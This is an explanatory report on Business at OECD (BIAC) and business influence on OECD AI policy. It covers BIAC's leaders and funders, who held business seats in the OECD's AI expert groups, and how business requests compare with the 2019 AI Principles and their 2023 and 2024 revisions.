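# Business at OECD (BIAC) and industry's voice in OECD AI policy

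## What Business at OECD is and who leads it

Business at OECD is the body through which national business federations advise the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of 38 governments that compares its members' policies, publishes economic data and writes common standards. The advisory body is formally named the Business and Industry Advisory Committee to the OECD and is still also known as BIAC. It works on subjects ranging from tax to chemicals, and began substantial work on AI when OECD governments started writing the OECD AI Principles, which they adopted in May 2019 and revised in 2024.

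The Principles are part of an OECD Recommendation. The OECD Council, where every member government has a seat, adopts Recommendations by agreement of all its members. Unlike an OECD Decision, a Recommendation is not legally binding, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it. Adhering to one is a political commitment. The other adherents expect a government to do its best to carry out the Recommendation, and OECD committees follow up on whether it has. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere. Legislators can give a Recommendation's wording legal force by using it in binding laws.

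### A seat without a vote

BIAC was created in 1962, a year after the OECD, as a result of an OECD Council decision. The OECD still quotes wording that gives BIAC "the sole objective of acting as interlocutor for the OECD" and easing the OECD's dialogue with business. BIAC is a private organisation with its own constitution and is not part of the OECD's staff.

BIAC's representatives attend committee meetings, speak and submit papers, but they do not vote. According to Keidanren, the Japanese business federation and a BIAC member, officials from national governments run the policy committees, while BIAC and its trade union counterpart contribute recommendations as official advisory bodies. Not having a vote matters less than it would in a parliament, because OECD governments settle most texts by consensus. But a government that dislikes a sentence can hold up the whole text, whereas BIAC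 has to find a government willing to do that for it.

The trade union counterpart is the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which, like BIAC, advises across all of the OECD's work. The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC), which represents the engineers and organisations that keep the internet running, have a recognised role only in digital policy. Digital Watch's *Going digital, stakeholder session* (2019) reported that all four spoke in a session of the OECD's digital summit in March 2019. Business was therefore never the only outside group the OECD heard from on AI, though only BIAC and TUAC also have standing in the committees on trade, tax or employment, where many issues that concern AI companies come up.

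### How a business position reaches an OECD meeting

In 2025, BIAC had 47 national federations as members, along with 16 observers from countries outside the OECD and 66 international sector associations, according to its annual report, *Competitive Through Connections* (2026). The national members include Keidanren, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) and the United States Council for International Business (USCIB). A company that wants a say on AI policy goes through its federation, which can nominate the company's employees as delegates, according to BIAC's *Business Network* page. There are more than 3,000 such delegates across about 30 policy groups.

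BIAC's main group for AI is its digital committee, which follows the work of the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and has changed its name along with it. BIAC's committee meets online twice a month and brings company specialists together with OECD staff, according to Business at OECD's *Innovation and Technology* page. When an OECD draft on AI is circulating, the delegates compare what their companies and federations want from it and look for a position they can all accept. Business at OECD describes this as a consensus-based process that emphasizes compromise and in which the national federations shape the final position.

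Because of that procedure, a BIAC paper is good evidence of what the federations were jointly prepared to sign, but it does not show which company asked for a given passage or which demands were dropped. A company unhappy with the compromise can still lobby its own government separately.

Members of the digital committee then take the position to the twice-yearly meetings of the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and to sessions of its working parties and expert groups, where government delegates decide what to do with it. BIAC's leaders also meet the OECD's Secretary-General and the member governments' ambassadors early each year, and they join the annual meeting of ministers. On 15 January 2019, four months before governments adopted the AI Principles, BIAC presented its 16-page statement *Expanding Digital Opportunities* (2019) to the ambassadors. At the ministers' meeting that May, the heads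 of USCIB and of the drinks company Pernod Ricard formally addressed the governments, according to Business at OECD's *Tackling COVID-19, Addressing Business Priorities for Global Governance* (2020).

Some of these contacts have little to do with consensus. In September 2019, BIAC and the US mission to the OECD held a roundtable for ambassadors on data sharing and AI, with a Microsoft vice-president as the featured speaker.

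BIAC says it makes more than 280 policy submissions a year and that its federations represent over 10 million companies. The second figure is the federations' combined membership, and nearly all of those companies have no part in OECD business. In the year to May 2021, BIAC arranged for about 1,000 people to take part in OECD meetings.

### Who pays

The federations' leaders make up BIAC's General Assembly, which approves the accounts and the annual budget, according to Business at OECD's *Governance* page. Companies can voluntarily give money or lend staff through a programme called Friends of Business at OECD, but each needs the backing of a national federation to join. BIAC's descriptions of the programme don't give amounts, so they don't show how much BIAC depends on this money.

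In return, BIAC offers companies "high visibility". A UnitedHealth Group executive said in 2020 that the company had used the programme to coordinate its advocacy through BIAC's network of federations. A Pernod Ricard executive valued the programme for helping committee work reach a higher level inside the OECD.

The programme has grown, and technology companies now make up a larger share of it. BIAC named 12 Friends for 2019–2020, and Facebook was the only large technology platform among them. The 2025 list has 26, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, HP and the telecoms company Telefónica.

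Funding BIAC is only loosely linked to leading its digital committee. Of the eleven people who led the committee in March 2026, two came from companies on the 2025 list of Friends, Microsoft and Telefónica. Google was not a Friend in 2025, but a Google employee co-chaired BIAC's tax committee that year. Companies also lend staff, which is a more direct form of help because these employees do BIAC's daily work. Business at OECD's *Secretariat* page listed three of them around the start of 2026, from Amazon and the Japanese insurers Sompo and Dai-ichi Life. The Amazon employee worked on tax, and none of the three had AI in the job description.

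### The head of staff and the elected chair

Two people could be said to lead BIAC, and their titles are easy to confuse, partly because the OECD has its own Secretary-General. BIAC's General Assembly appoints the head of its Paris staff and elects the chair, a business figure who leads delegations to ministers and ambassadors.

Tadahiro Asami stepped down as Secretary General, the head of staff, in December 2012. Bernhard Welschke, a managing director at the German federation BDI, took over in April 2013, according to RSPP's *New BIAC Secretary General appointed*, a BIAC announcement on the website of the Russian industrialists' union. Welschke stayed until July 2018. Russel Mills succeeded him on 3 September 2018, after four decades in business, partly in the chemical industry, and more than five years as chair of BIAC's environment and energy committee, according to Health & Fitness Association's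 *Russel Mills Named New Secretary General at Business at OECD* (2018).

Hanni Rosenbaum, who joined BIAC in 1997 and was Mills's deputy, now leads the staff as Executive Director. She took over between May 2020, when BIAC's yearly review still listed Mills as Secretary General, and May 2021. The exact month is uncertain because the next annual report, Business at OECD's *Virtually connected, results driven* (2021), mentions an Executive Director in connection with October 2020 but also gives Rosenbaum that title in the caption to a photograph from 2019, when she was still deputy. It is unclear why the title changed. BIAC's description of its governance still refers to "our Secretary-General or Executive Director", which suggests that the old title fell out of use without being formally abolished.

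Phil O'Reilly of New Zealand chaired BIAC from 2013 until 19 May 2021, when the General Assembly elected Charles (Rick) Johnston, who runs government affairs for the American bank Citi. LDDK, the Latvian employers' confederation, carried the announcement on its site as *Business at OECD elects new chair to lead business diplomacy efforts* (2021). Johnston was still chair in June 2026. Mills and O'Reilly therefore led BIAC when governments adopted the AI Principles, and Rosenbaum and Johnston led it when governments revised them.

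### Who has chaired the digital committee

Joseph Alhadeff, the chief privacy strategist of the software company Oracle, chaired BIAC's digital committee and was the best-known business voice on digital policy at the OECD for most of the 2010s. He died on 27 May 2017 (ICC (2017)), more than a year before the OECD convened its expert group on AI, so he had no part in the talks on the AI Principles.

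By the 2019–2020 reporting year the committee had two co-chairs, Julie Brill and Makoto Yokozawa. Brill was Microsoft's chief privacy officer and had earlier sat on the US Federal Trade Commission. Yokozawa worked at the Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese research and IT company. It is less certain who led the committee between Alhadeff's death and the spring of 2019, which matters because the expert group did its drafting in those months. A quotation in ICC's *Global business welcomes adoption of OECD Principles on Government Access* confirms that Yokozawa was still co-chair in December 2022, when the OECD adopted its declaration on government access to personal data.

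Christopher Sharrock of Microsoft was a co-chair by the 2023 ministerial meeting, where the participants' list included him in that role (OECD's *Christopher Sharrock*). He attended the May 2024 ministers' meeting in the same role. So a Microsoft executive was a co-chair both in the year after governments adopted the AI Principles and in the month they revised them. Because a co-chair steers a discussion among federations that all have to agree, this is evidence of Microsoft's standing among its peers and its willingness to supply people, but it doesn't show whether the papers favored Microsoft as a result.

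The latest full list of leaders is in Business at OECD's *2026 Policy Group Profiles* (March 2026). The co-chairs are Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen of Netcompany, a Danish IT services company, and Miho Naganuma of the Japanese technology company NEC. Sharrock is now one of nine vice-chairs. The others come from IBM, Intel, Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, the retailer Walmart, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the Australian and Czech business federations.

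The leadership comes from established companies, several of which mainly buy AI or build it into services for clients. It includes no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Amazon, although Google and Amazon each have a vice-chair on BIAC's consumer policy committee. These companies can still send delegates, as any company can with a federation's nomination.

The staff have changed less than the chairs. Nicole Primmer, BIAC's Deputy Executive Director, oversees digital policy, tax and education. Primmer joined BIAC in 2000 after working for USCIB and NEC, and was its senior policy director when governments adopted the AI Principles. Maylis Berviller, a policy manager since 2021, leads the day-to-day engagement on AI. Barry O'Brien of IBM provides similar continuity among the company representatives, having been a vice-chair of the committee in 2019–2020 and again in 2026.

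### Moves from government and the OECD into business

Two of the people on the 2026 list used to work for governments or the OECD. Sharrock was Britain's ambassador to the OECD and, as dean of its ambassadors, led the seven-month selection that made Mathias Cormann Secretary-General (OECD, 2021). While still ambassador, he wrote a warm paragraph for BIAC's review of 2019–2020, saying that his colleagues "greatly value" their more interactive meetings with business.

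Knudsen became a Deputy Secretary-General of the OECD in January 2019, and the OECD lists science, technology and innovation among the subjects he covered. He was still in that post in April 2024, according to the OECD's list of its leadership. In November 2025, BIAC listed him as co-chair of its digital committee.

Whitney Baird, who heads the member federation USCIB, led the US mission to the OECD from 2020 to 2022, according to Business at OECD. Of the three, only Knudsen moved to business from the OECD itself, while Sharrock and Baird had worked for OECD member governments.

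These moves show that companies and federations value people who know how OECD committees reach agreement and whom the delegates already know. Such people are an advantage to a body that has no vote and must rely on persuasion. The moves are also a reason to ask how officials treat a lobby that may later offer them work. They are not evidence that any of the three favoured business while in public office, and an ambassador's polite remarks in an annual report are weak support for that charge.

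Sharrock was on the business side for the 2024 revision of the AI Principles, so his knowledge of the OECD could have helped BIAC then. Knudsen was working for the OECD when governments adopted the Principles in 2019, and as late as the month before the revision, so his knowledge could not have helped BIAC from the business side on either occasion.

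## Who represented business in the OECD's AI expert groups

Four people represented BIAC in the expert group that did the preparatory work for the OECD AI Principles. They worked for IBM, Microsoft, Google and Facebook, although the OECD named only IBM and Microsoft as their employers in its published list of members.

In May 2018, the governments' digital committee agreed to form the group, according to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its task was to scope principles that would encourage both trust in AI and its adoption, so that governments could draft a Recommendation the following year. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Its chair was Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the governments' committee.

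Two subgroups did the more technical work. One covered what AI is, and the other covered the "lifecycle" of an AI system, the stages from design to operation. The subgroups had four co-moderators, none of whom held a BIAC seat. They came from Mexico's telecoms regulator, a Slovenian research institute, the US National Science Foundation and INRIA, the French national computing research institute.

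The group's final output document went to the governments' committee, which used it to develop the draft Recommendation. O'Brien's biographies on OECD websites therefore overstate the group's role when they credit it with drafting the Recommendation. In November 2019, six months after governments adopted the Principles, the OECD published a paper on the group's deliberations, setting out a shared understanding of what an AI system is and describing its lifecycle.

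### BIAC's four members

Barry O'Brien handled government and regulatory affairs at IBM in Ireland, and Carolyn Nguyen directed a technology policy group at Microsoft. The OECD's list includes job titles but no employers for the other two, Ludovic Peran and Norberto Andrade.

In July 2019, USCIB, BIAC's American member federation, reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had sat on the group. The agenda of a February 2020 OECD meeting lists Andrade as a privacy and public policy manager at Facebook, the same job title as in the earlier list. That leaves Google for Peran. RAISE Summit's *Ludovic Peran*, a conference biography, describes him as a Google product manager and former member of the OECD's expert group. The evidence for Andrade's affiliation is close to direct, and the inference about Peran's is strong.

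BIAC represents business federations across the OECD's member countries, but all four of its seats went to employees of large American technology companies. No bank, manufacturer or small firm had a seat. BIAC may have picked the people who knew most about AI, but they came from a much narrower range of businesses than its members represent.

USCIB also wrote that the four companies' experts "actively shaped" the Recommendation. The federation was telling its members that their effort had made a difference, and it did not identify any passage that the experts had changed.

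### How large was the business share?

The list has 55 members. Government delegations and the European Commission account for 33 of them, BIAC for four, the trade unions' committee TUAC for two, the civil society council CSISAC for two and the technical community's ITAC for one. The other 13 were invited experts, which makes it difficult to count how many members represented business.

Five of the 13 had links to companies or company laboratories. They were Verity Harding of DeepMind, Jason Stanley of the Canadian firm Element AI, Michel Morvan of the French software company Cosmo Tech, Dudu Mimran of Telekom Innovation Laboratories in Israel, and Jack Clark of OpenAI. Clark is the hardest to classify, because OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, just after the group's last meeting. Morvan also headed a research institute.

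| Who counts as business | Members | Share of all 55 | Share of the 22 outside government delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIAC's members only | 4 | 7% | 18% |
| BIAC's members and company-linked invitees, without OpenAI | 8 | 15% | 36% |
| The same, with OpenAI | 9 | 16% | 41% |

The same list can therefore be used to present business as marginal, at 7%, or prominent, at 41%. The 16% figure seems the fairest for the group as a whole, since it counts company employees whether the OECD or BIAC invited them. The higher percentages are useful for judging which outsiders governments heard from.

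Even the 16% figure omits some people with ties to business. Marko Grobelnik, who held a Slovenian government seat and co-moderated the subgroup on defining AI, was also chief executive of the company Quintelligence, according to a 2020 biography. Michael Witbrock, an IBM researcher, contributed to the subgroups but was not one of the 55 members. Google's parent company also owned DeepMind, so that corporate group had two members, one in a BIAC seat and one as an invited expert.

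By any of these counts, business was a minority in a group where government delegations held 60% of the places. BIAC had twice as many seats as either the unions' committee or the civil society council, and company-linked invitees widened business's lead over both.

### From the first expert group to a wider network

The governments' committee used the approach again in July 2019, when it agreed to create the OECD.AI Network of Experts. The network is an informal body that first met on 26–27 February 2020. It depends on a mandate from the committee, which renewed the mandate every year up to 2024. The OECD (2020) asked the network to work on a way to classify AI systems and on practical guidance for carrying out the Principles.

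O'Brien, Nguyen and Andrade moved from the old group to the new one, as did Harding, Morvan and Clark. The OECD's booklet of members' biographies lists at least eleven people from companies or OpenAI. Intel and the French defence and technology company Thales were among the newcomers.

Besides giving advice, some companies supplied data that officials consult, which a count of seats does not capture. During the first meeting, the OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, a website that collects data on AI and AI policy, and invited the site's non-government partners to present the data and functions they were providing. Three of the four speakers named in the record came from Microsoft or its subsidiary LinkedIn.

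In early 2022 the committee turned the network's group on national AI policies into an official OECD body, the Working Party on AI Governance. It shares the acronym AIGO with the 2018–2019 group but is a different kind of body, made up mostly of national officials responsible for AI policy, who direct the OECD's work in the field. According to the OECD, BIAC and the three other stakeholder bodies take part in the Working Party. They also nominate people to the network, whose expert groups contribute to the OECD's work through the Working Party.

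In July 2024, the OECD formed a partnership with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which 15 founding members had launched in 2020. The combined partnership uses the GPAI name and has 46 member countries plus the European Union. Its main working body, the Plenary, approves the work programme. Business leaders, unions and civil society organisations attend as observers and can speak but cannot make decisions, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

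A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's proposals. It includes representatives of business and civil society, but the OECD's description does not mention trade unions. O'Brien, who chairs BIAC's own steering group on AI, was the nominee for the business place in 2025, according to the OECD's *Barry O'Brien*. This seat may be worth more than several in an expert group, because its holder sees proposals before most governments discuss them. The partnership's agenda matters to companies. In February 2026, its priorities included AI agents and wider participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework (GPAI, 2026).

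### Who gets a place, and on what terms

Under the OECD's 2024 terms of reference for the network, BIAC can nominate a company employee to an expert group, as can governments and the other three stakeholder bodies. OECD staff pass the nomination to the group's co-chairs, who decide whether to invite the person. The co-chairs and staff can also invite people nobody has nominated, for instance to bring in missing expertise.

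Each stakeholder body may have up to two full members in an expert group, and any further nominees join as observers. Observers take part in the same way as members. The only practical difference is that members may get priority when space at a physical meeting is short, so the two-member limit is not a firm cap on business participation.

Membership lasts one year, and the co-chairs can renew it based on the expert's attendance and contribution and the group's needs. Groups meet online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. The OECD pays no fees and usually doesn't cover travel costs. These terms are easier to meet for someone whose employer treats OECD meetings as part of the job than for a small charity's only policy officer.

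The rules are less clear about whom an expert represents. Experts do not represent the OECD. They usually hold their places because of their jobs, and when they change jobs, the body that nominated them reconsiders the nomination. Yet under the rules, they should also exercise judgement "irrespective of personal interests" and of the interests of whoever appointed them. A Google policy manager nominated by BIAC is thus supposed to contribute the company's knowledge but set aside its interests, which is difficult for someone whose job is to promote the company's positions.

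Under the rules, experts should avoid conflicts of interest and the appearance of them, and should report any that arise to the staff and co-chairs, who deal with them case by case. An expert with a conflict can sit out the discussion or appoint a temporary replacement. The rules don't require experts to file or publish a declaration of interests. They also don't specify whether an expert has a conflict when a recommendation would affect their employer, a situation most business members would be in most of the time.

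Expert groups have little formal power, which limits the damage. They issue no official guidance, and OECD staff draft their reports. Co-chairs aim for full consensus but can accept a "rough" consensus, where a majority agrees and only a minority objects, so business members cannot veto a report on their own.

### Recent business members and co-chairs

Google is prominent in the OECD's published profiles of network members. The profiles list two Google employees, Andre Nakazawa and William Carter, in the group on AI risk and accountability. A third, Rafaela Nicolazzi, appears in the OECD's list of business members for the group on AI, data and privacy. Alexandra Belias, a policy manager at DeepMind, is listed in her OECD profile as a member of the group on computing and the environment. The profiles have no dates, so some of these people may have left. They also don't show who nominated each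 person, so it is impossible to tell how many of the four came through BIAC.

Co-chairs have more say than ordinary members, since they help set a group's direction and decide on nominations. IBM's O'Brien co-chaired the OECD's group on trustworthy AI for two years, and Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, was one of three co-chairs of the group on AI futures when it began in 2023. The others were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Michael Schönstein of the German labour ministry, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). OECD staff select co-chairs in consultation with member countries and are supposed to balance government, business and civil society. IBM's posts are therefore evidence that officials valued its people, rather than that BIAC could place them.

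### Is this corporate capture?

Corporate capture means that public bodies come to serve the firms they oversee instead of the public. The OECD doesn't regulate AI companies, so a charge of capture would have to be that companies steer the standards governments then adopt.

McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, argues in *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance* that large technology companies adopt the language of human rights and the rule of law inside international organisations and use it to promote flexible rules that suit them. McNeil names the OECD's expert groups and BIAC's reports among the channels they use. But the work is a set of presentation slides outlining an argument, and it does not measure whether the companies changed any text.

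*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study of 100 news articles by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, provides a much larger body of evidence. Twenty-five of the articles came from a researchers' collection on regulation and capture, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two researchers labelled each article using a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology. They found 249 instances, and no sign of capture in 11 of the Reuters articles.

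The labels involve a good deal of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two researchers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues also say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether it affects the resulting rules.

The bigger problem for judging BIAC's influence is that the study doesn't cover the OECD. None of the four events was an OECD event, and the searches were for AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain. Birhane and colleagues mention the OECD only as the publisher of a 2017 report on preventing capture, whose advice they repeat. The 249 instances are therefore not evidence about the expert groups.

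Their definitions can still be applied to the OECD, with mixed results. They define one mechanism, direct involvement in rule-making, as taking part in developing law or policy without a clear mandate. BIAC's members had a mandate, because governments had set up the expert group and included business in it. They define lobbying as any communication meant to influence an official's decision, which would include every BIAC paper and every trade union paper. That definition is too broad to separate harmful attempts at influence from the rest.

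Kaur and May (2025) try to distinguish legitimate from undue business influence in *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking*, a background note they wrote as OECD staff for a committee on competition policy. The note does not review the OECD's own AI groups. They argue that businesses have a legitimate role in informing policy, but that influence becomes undue when it seeks to put the influencer's interest above the public's, or when it undermines accountability through outsized weight or deception. Because harm is hard to prove, they suggest looking at the process: whether contacts are open, decision-makers are independent and hear independent experts, and different interests have equal access. They add that advisory groups become riskier when corporate interests dominate them and crowd out consumers, smaller businesses or independent experts.

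By those tests, the 2018–2019 group does not look captured. Governments held most of the seats and wrote the Recommendation afterwards, and the invited experts included academics from MIT and Harvard. The group does less well on equal access, because BIAC outnumbered the unions two to one and none of its seats went to small firms. It also falls short on openness, because the official list did not show that two of the business members worked for Google and Facebook.

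### What a membership list cannot show

A membership list shows who had a seat, but not who attended, who spoke or whose wording was kept. For the present network, the OECD records meetings and tracks attendance, but it normally leaves names out of any summary it publishes, and participants are not allowed to disclose the discussions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much a business member contributed.

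Affiliation is also an imperfect guide to opinion. A government delegate may argue for light regulation without prompting from a company, and a company researcher may want stricter rules than their employer does. The expert group's records also would not show whether a company had separately lobbied its own government.

The deeper difficulty, Kaur and May note, is that nobody can observe the policy that would have emerged without the influence. The best evidence would be successive drafts with each member's comments attached. Without those, one can look for a request that BIAC alone made before governments settled the text and that then appeared in the wording.

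## What business asked for and what the OECD AI Principles say

Since adopting the OECD AI Principles, governments have revised them twice, in November 2023 and May 2024. BIAC's requests can only have influenced wording that governments agreed on afterwards, so a comparison has to consider dates as well as wording.

### The ten Principles

The first five principles are mainly for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals who build, deploy or operate AI. The other five are recommendations to governments. In the current text of the OECD Recommendation they are, in brief:

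- 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: use AI to benefit people and the planet, including by reducing inequalities.
- 1.2 The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: respect these throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as human oversight.
- 1.3 Transparency and explainability: let people know when they are dealing with AI, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge the output.
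- 1.4 Robustness, security and safety: keep systems safe in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions.
- 1.5 Accountability: make data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every phase.
- 2.1 Invest in AI research and development.
- 2.2 Foster an inclusive ecosystem of data, computing power and shared knowledge.
- 2.3 Shape an enabling policy environment that is "interoperable", meaning that different countries' rules work together.
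- 2.4 Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market.
- 2.5 Cooperate internationally, including on technical standards.

The wording leaves companies and governments a lot of discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" appears seven times in the ten Principles. Under the Principles, companies should explain the data and logic behind a decision only "where feasible and useful".

### From the expert group to adoption

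After the expert group reported, the governments' digital committee consulted other OECD bodies on its draft Recommendation and approved the text at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019. Dixon (2019), in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, put the approval at about 4 pm on the second day. Pam Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, had represented civil society in the expert group and also attended the committee's meetings, so outside groups could follow the text while governments negotiated it.

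The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation at its ministers' meeting on 22 May. According to the OECD (2019), 42 countries backed it: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The following month, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the Recommendation.

A business paper published after the committee approved the draft in mid-March 2019 was very probably too late to influence the original text, although ministers could in theory have reopened the draft in May.

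### Several groups took credit

On the day the OECD adopted the AI Principles, USCIB (2019) announced that its members, working through BIAC, had "contributed directly" to the five principles and five recommendations. Its president, Peter Robinson, said the members had "played a direct role" in shaping them. USCIB also wrote that the Principles were, "importantly", "not prescriptive".

Civil society made a similar claim on the same day. According to CSISAC's *AI Artificial Intelligence OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019), groups working through the council "played a key role" in developing the Principles. The trade unions also pointed to their part in the process. These claims can all be true, because a group can contribute to a text without being responsible for any particular sentence. USCIB's members did take part, but neither USCIB nor CSISAC identified a passage that would have been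 different without its help.

USCIB's praise for principles that are "not prescriptive" shows what American business liked about the outcome, but it is weaker evidence of what business achieved. Governments had chosen to aim for a non-binding Recommendation before the expert group first met, so business representatives in the group did not bring about that choice, though they may have helped to loosen individual phrases. USCIB also welcomed the demands on companies to be transparent and accountable, so it was not only praising a lack of obligations.

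### What BIAC published before and after the draft

In a January 2019 statement to OECD ambassadors, two months before the committee approved the draft, BIAC called the OECD's work on AI principles "critical" and stressed that business and other stakeholders should have input. BIAC did not ask for any particular principle in the statement.

BIAC's more specific requests were about digital policy in general. It wanted countries to cooperate to make their regulatory frameworks interoperable, and cited its own joint research, which estimated that diverging rules cost more than $780 billion a year in financial services alone. It offered to support further OECD work on the effects of data localisation, which requires companies to store or process data inside a country. In a passage on consumer policy that mentions AI, it asked the OECD to advise governments against regulating technologies that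 had not yet reached "market-maturity", but the Principles contain no such advice.

BIAC's next statement, Business at OECD's *Top 10 business priorities* (2019), was for the ministers who adopted the Principles. It praised the AI guidance as the product of a multi-stakeholder process. It also asked the OECD to develop standards on cross-border data flows, and argued that forced localisation widens the gap between more and less digitally advanced countries. The OECD circulated the paper on 13 May, according to the cover of the French version, Business at OECD's *Dix priorités phares des entreprises* (2019). The committee had approved its draft of the Principles two months earlier.

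There appears to be no published BIAC submission to the expert group. BIAC's four members may have argued for specific wording in meetings or private comments, but neither of these statements shows whether they did.

### The unions left a clearer trail

TUAC made earlier and more specific requests than BIAC. TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written after the expert group's first meeting in September 2018, repeated priorities the unions had first published in November 2017. The unions wanted humans to stay in command of AI systems and people to have a right to an explanation. They also wanted audits for bias and security risks, mandatory validation when companies test AI, and money to help workers keep or change their jobs.

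Some of this has a counterpart in the adopted text. Recommendation 2.4 commits governments to a "fair transition" for workers, including through social dialogue, the OECD's term for talks between employers, unions and often governments. Principles 1.2 and 1.3 cover human oversight and the ability to challenge an output. The text does not include obligatory testing or a dedicated transition fund. In *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a "fair transition"*, TUAC welcomed the result and listed subjects that it said needed more attention, including the monitoring of workers, bias in recruitment and personnel decisions, and liability when a machine harms someone's health.

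The unions would have a better case than business for having influenced the 2019 text if an early, specific request followed by similar wording were enough to prove influence. Even their case is incomplete, because BIAC's January statement also used the phrase "social dialogue", supporting the idea while warning that it was "not an end in itself".

Civil society groups wanted firmer limits. CSISAC had promoted the Universal Guidelines for AI, which more than 250 experts and 60 associations had endorsed. Three days before the committee's special meeting, EPIC (2019), an American privacy organisation, reported that its president, Marc Rotenberg, had urged the OECD to be "bold". CSISAC's announcement in May quoted Rotenberg's call for democratic countries to set "red lines" for certain uses of AI, but the Recommendation does not ban any uses.

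Civil society's representatives still welcomed the result. Dixon called the final version "strong" and singled out its human rights protections. Valeria Milanes, a member of CSISAC's steering committee, told a forum later in 2019 that the Recommendation reflected civil society's key principles, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence*. Business, unions and civil society could all welcome the same ten Principles partly because they are so general.

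### How BIAC's members applied the Principles

BIAC's most detailed work on the Principles came after adoption. In 2021 it enlisted Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor at the business school INSEAD, and the researcher Pal Boza to study seven member companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), AXA, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NEC and PwC. *Implementing the OECD AI Principles* (Evgeniou and Boza, 2022) describes one tool or practice from each company and matches it to one or more of the five values-based principles. The cases come from structured interviews about what each tool does, who uses it and where it falls short. The paper was a contribution to the OECD expert group on trustworthy AI, which was building a database of such tools.

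The principle of fairness is hard to apply because fairness has several statistical definitions, and a system that satisfies one may fail another. The Fairness Compass from AXA, a French insurer, is a decision tree that helps a project team choose a definition before it builds the system. The team first considers whether an existing policy, such as a quota, settles the choice. It then answers questions about the data and about which errors do the most harm. Each path through the tree ends in one definition, and the team records the reasons for its answers so that others can question the choice later.

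In the paper's fictional example, a company uses AI to help decide on promotions and has no quota for men or women. The path ends at "equalized opportunities", which usually means that a man and a woman who both merit promotion are equally likely to have the system recognise it. At the time, the tool worked only for systems that sort cases into categories, and it did not help engineers implement the chosen definition.

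AWS instead aimed to fill the gap between broad principles and narrow technical tests. It wrote recommendations for designing, deploying and operating machine-learning systems, including advice on training data, bias and human review. The case study is also partly an advertisement, since it lists AWS products and consultancy services.

Evgeniou and Boza's evidence comes from companies describing their own tools. These accounts help explain how a large firm turns a principle into a procedure, but the AXA and AWS cases include no measurements showing that the tools made any system fairer or safer.

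Evgeniou and Boza also recommend that regulators allow companies different ways to meet a principle, consult industry experts on transparency guidance and draw on technical standards. They suggest letting companies use sensitive data, such as gender, to detect bias. AXA's case study includes a request for "clear guidance", because a legal requirement to be "fair" doesn't specify which definition to use, and the wrong one can make outcomes worse. Companies can thus want both freedom in their methods and more precision about the goal, which USCIB's phrase "not prescriptive" does not capture.

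### The new definition of November 2023

The OECD's definition of an AI system may be the part of the Recommendation with the greatest legal effect. The OECD (2024) reported that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI had adopted the updated definition. In both, it helps determine which software the rules cover, so companies have a direct interest in how broad it is.

Under the revised definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. By adding "content", governments made clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, which produces material such as text and images.

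The governments' digital committee approved the new wording on 16 October 2023 in a joint session with its Working Party on AI Governance, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. BIAC takes part in the Working Party, but Business at OECD's *Digital Policy Committee* page lists no papers between December 2022 and July 2024, and none on the new definition or the wider revision in spring 2024. BIAC may have commented in meetings or in papers it did not list, so the list does not show whether it supported, opposed or changed either text.

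### What governments changed in 2024

The 2024 revision resulted from a five-year review of the Recommendation. In December 2023, the OECD sent the Working Party's delegates a questionnaire for that review, asking whether the Principles were still relevant and what difficulties arose in carrying them out. The review concluded that the Recommendation was "fit for purpose overall" but needed updating, especially for generative AI. Ministers adopted the revised text on 3 May 2024.

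The text now states that people should be able to override, repair or shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. It also states that AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. Governments also added references to environmental sustainability and the misuse of AI systems, and moved and expanded the text on managing risk.

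Two of the changes are especially relevant to BIAC. Governments added interoperable governance to the heading of recommendation 2.3, which had referred only to an "enabling policy environment". They also added responsible business conduct to principle 1.5, along with cooperation between AI companies, their suppliers and users. Responsible business conduct is the OECD's term for companies dealing with the harm their operations and supply chains may cause.

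In its statement to the same ministers' meeting, Business at OECD called for "coherent, interoperable frameworks" for data flows and AI. It said business was committed to responsible conduct but warned against "overly complex or duplicative" due diligence and reporting. The request for interoperability is consistent with the revision, but the review containing the proposed changes was already in ministers' papers on 24 April, so the statement probably came too late to alter the proposals.

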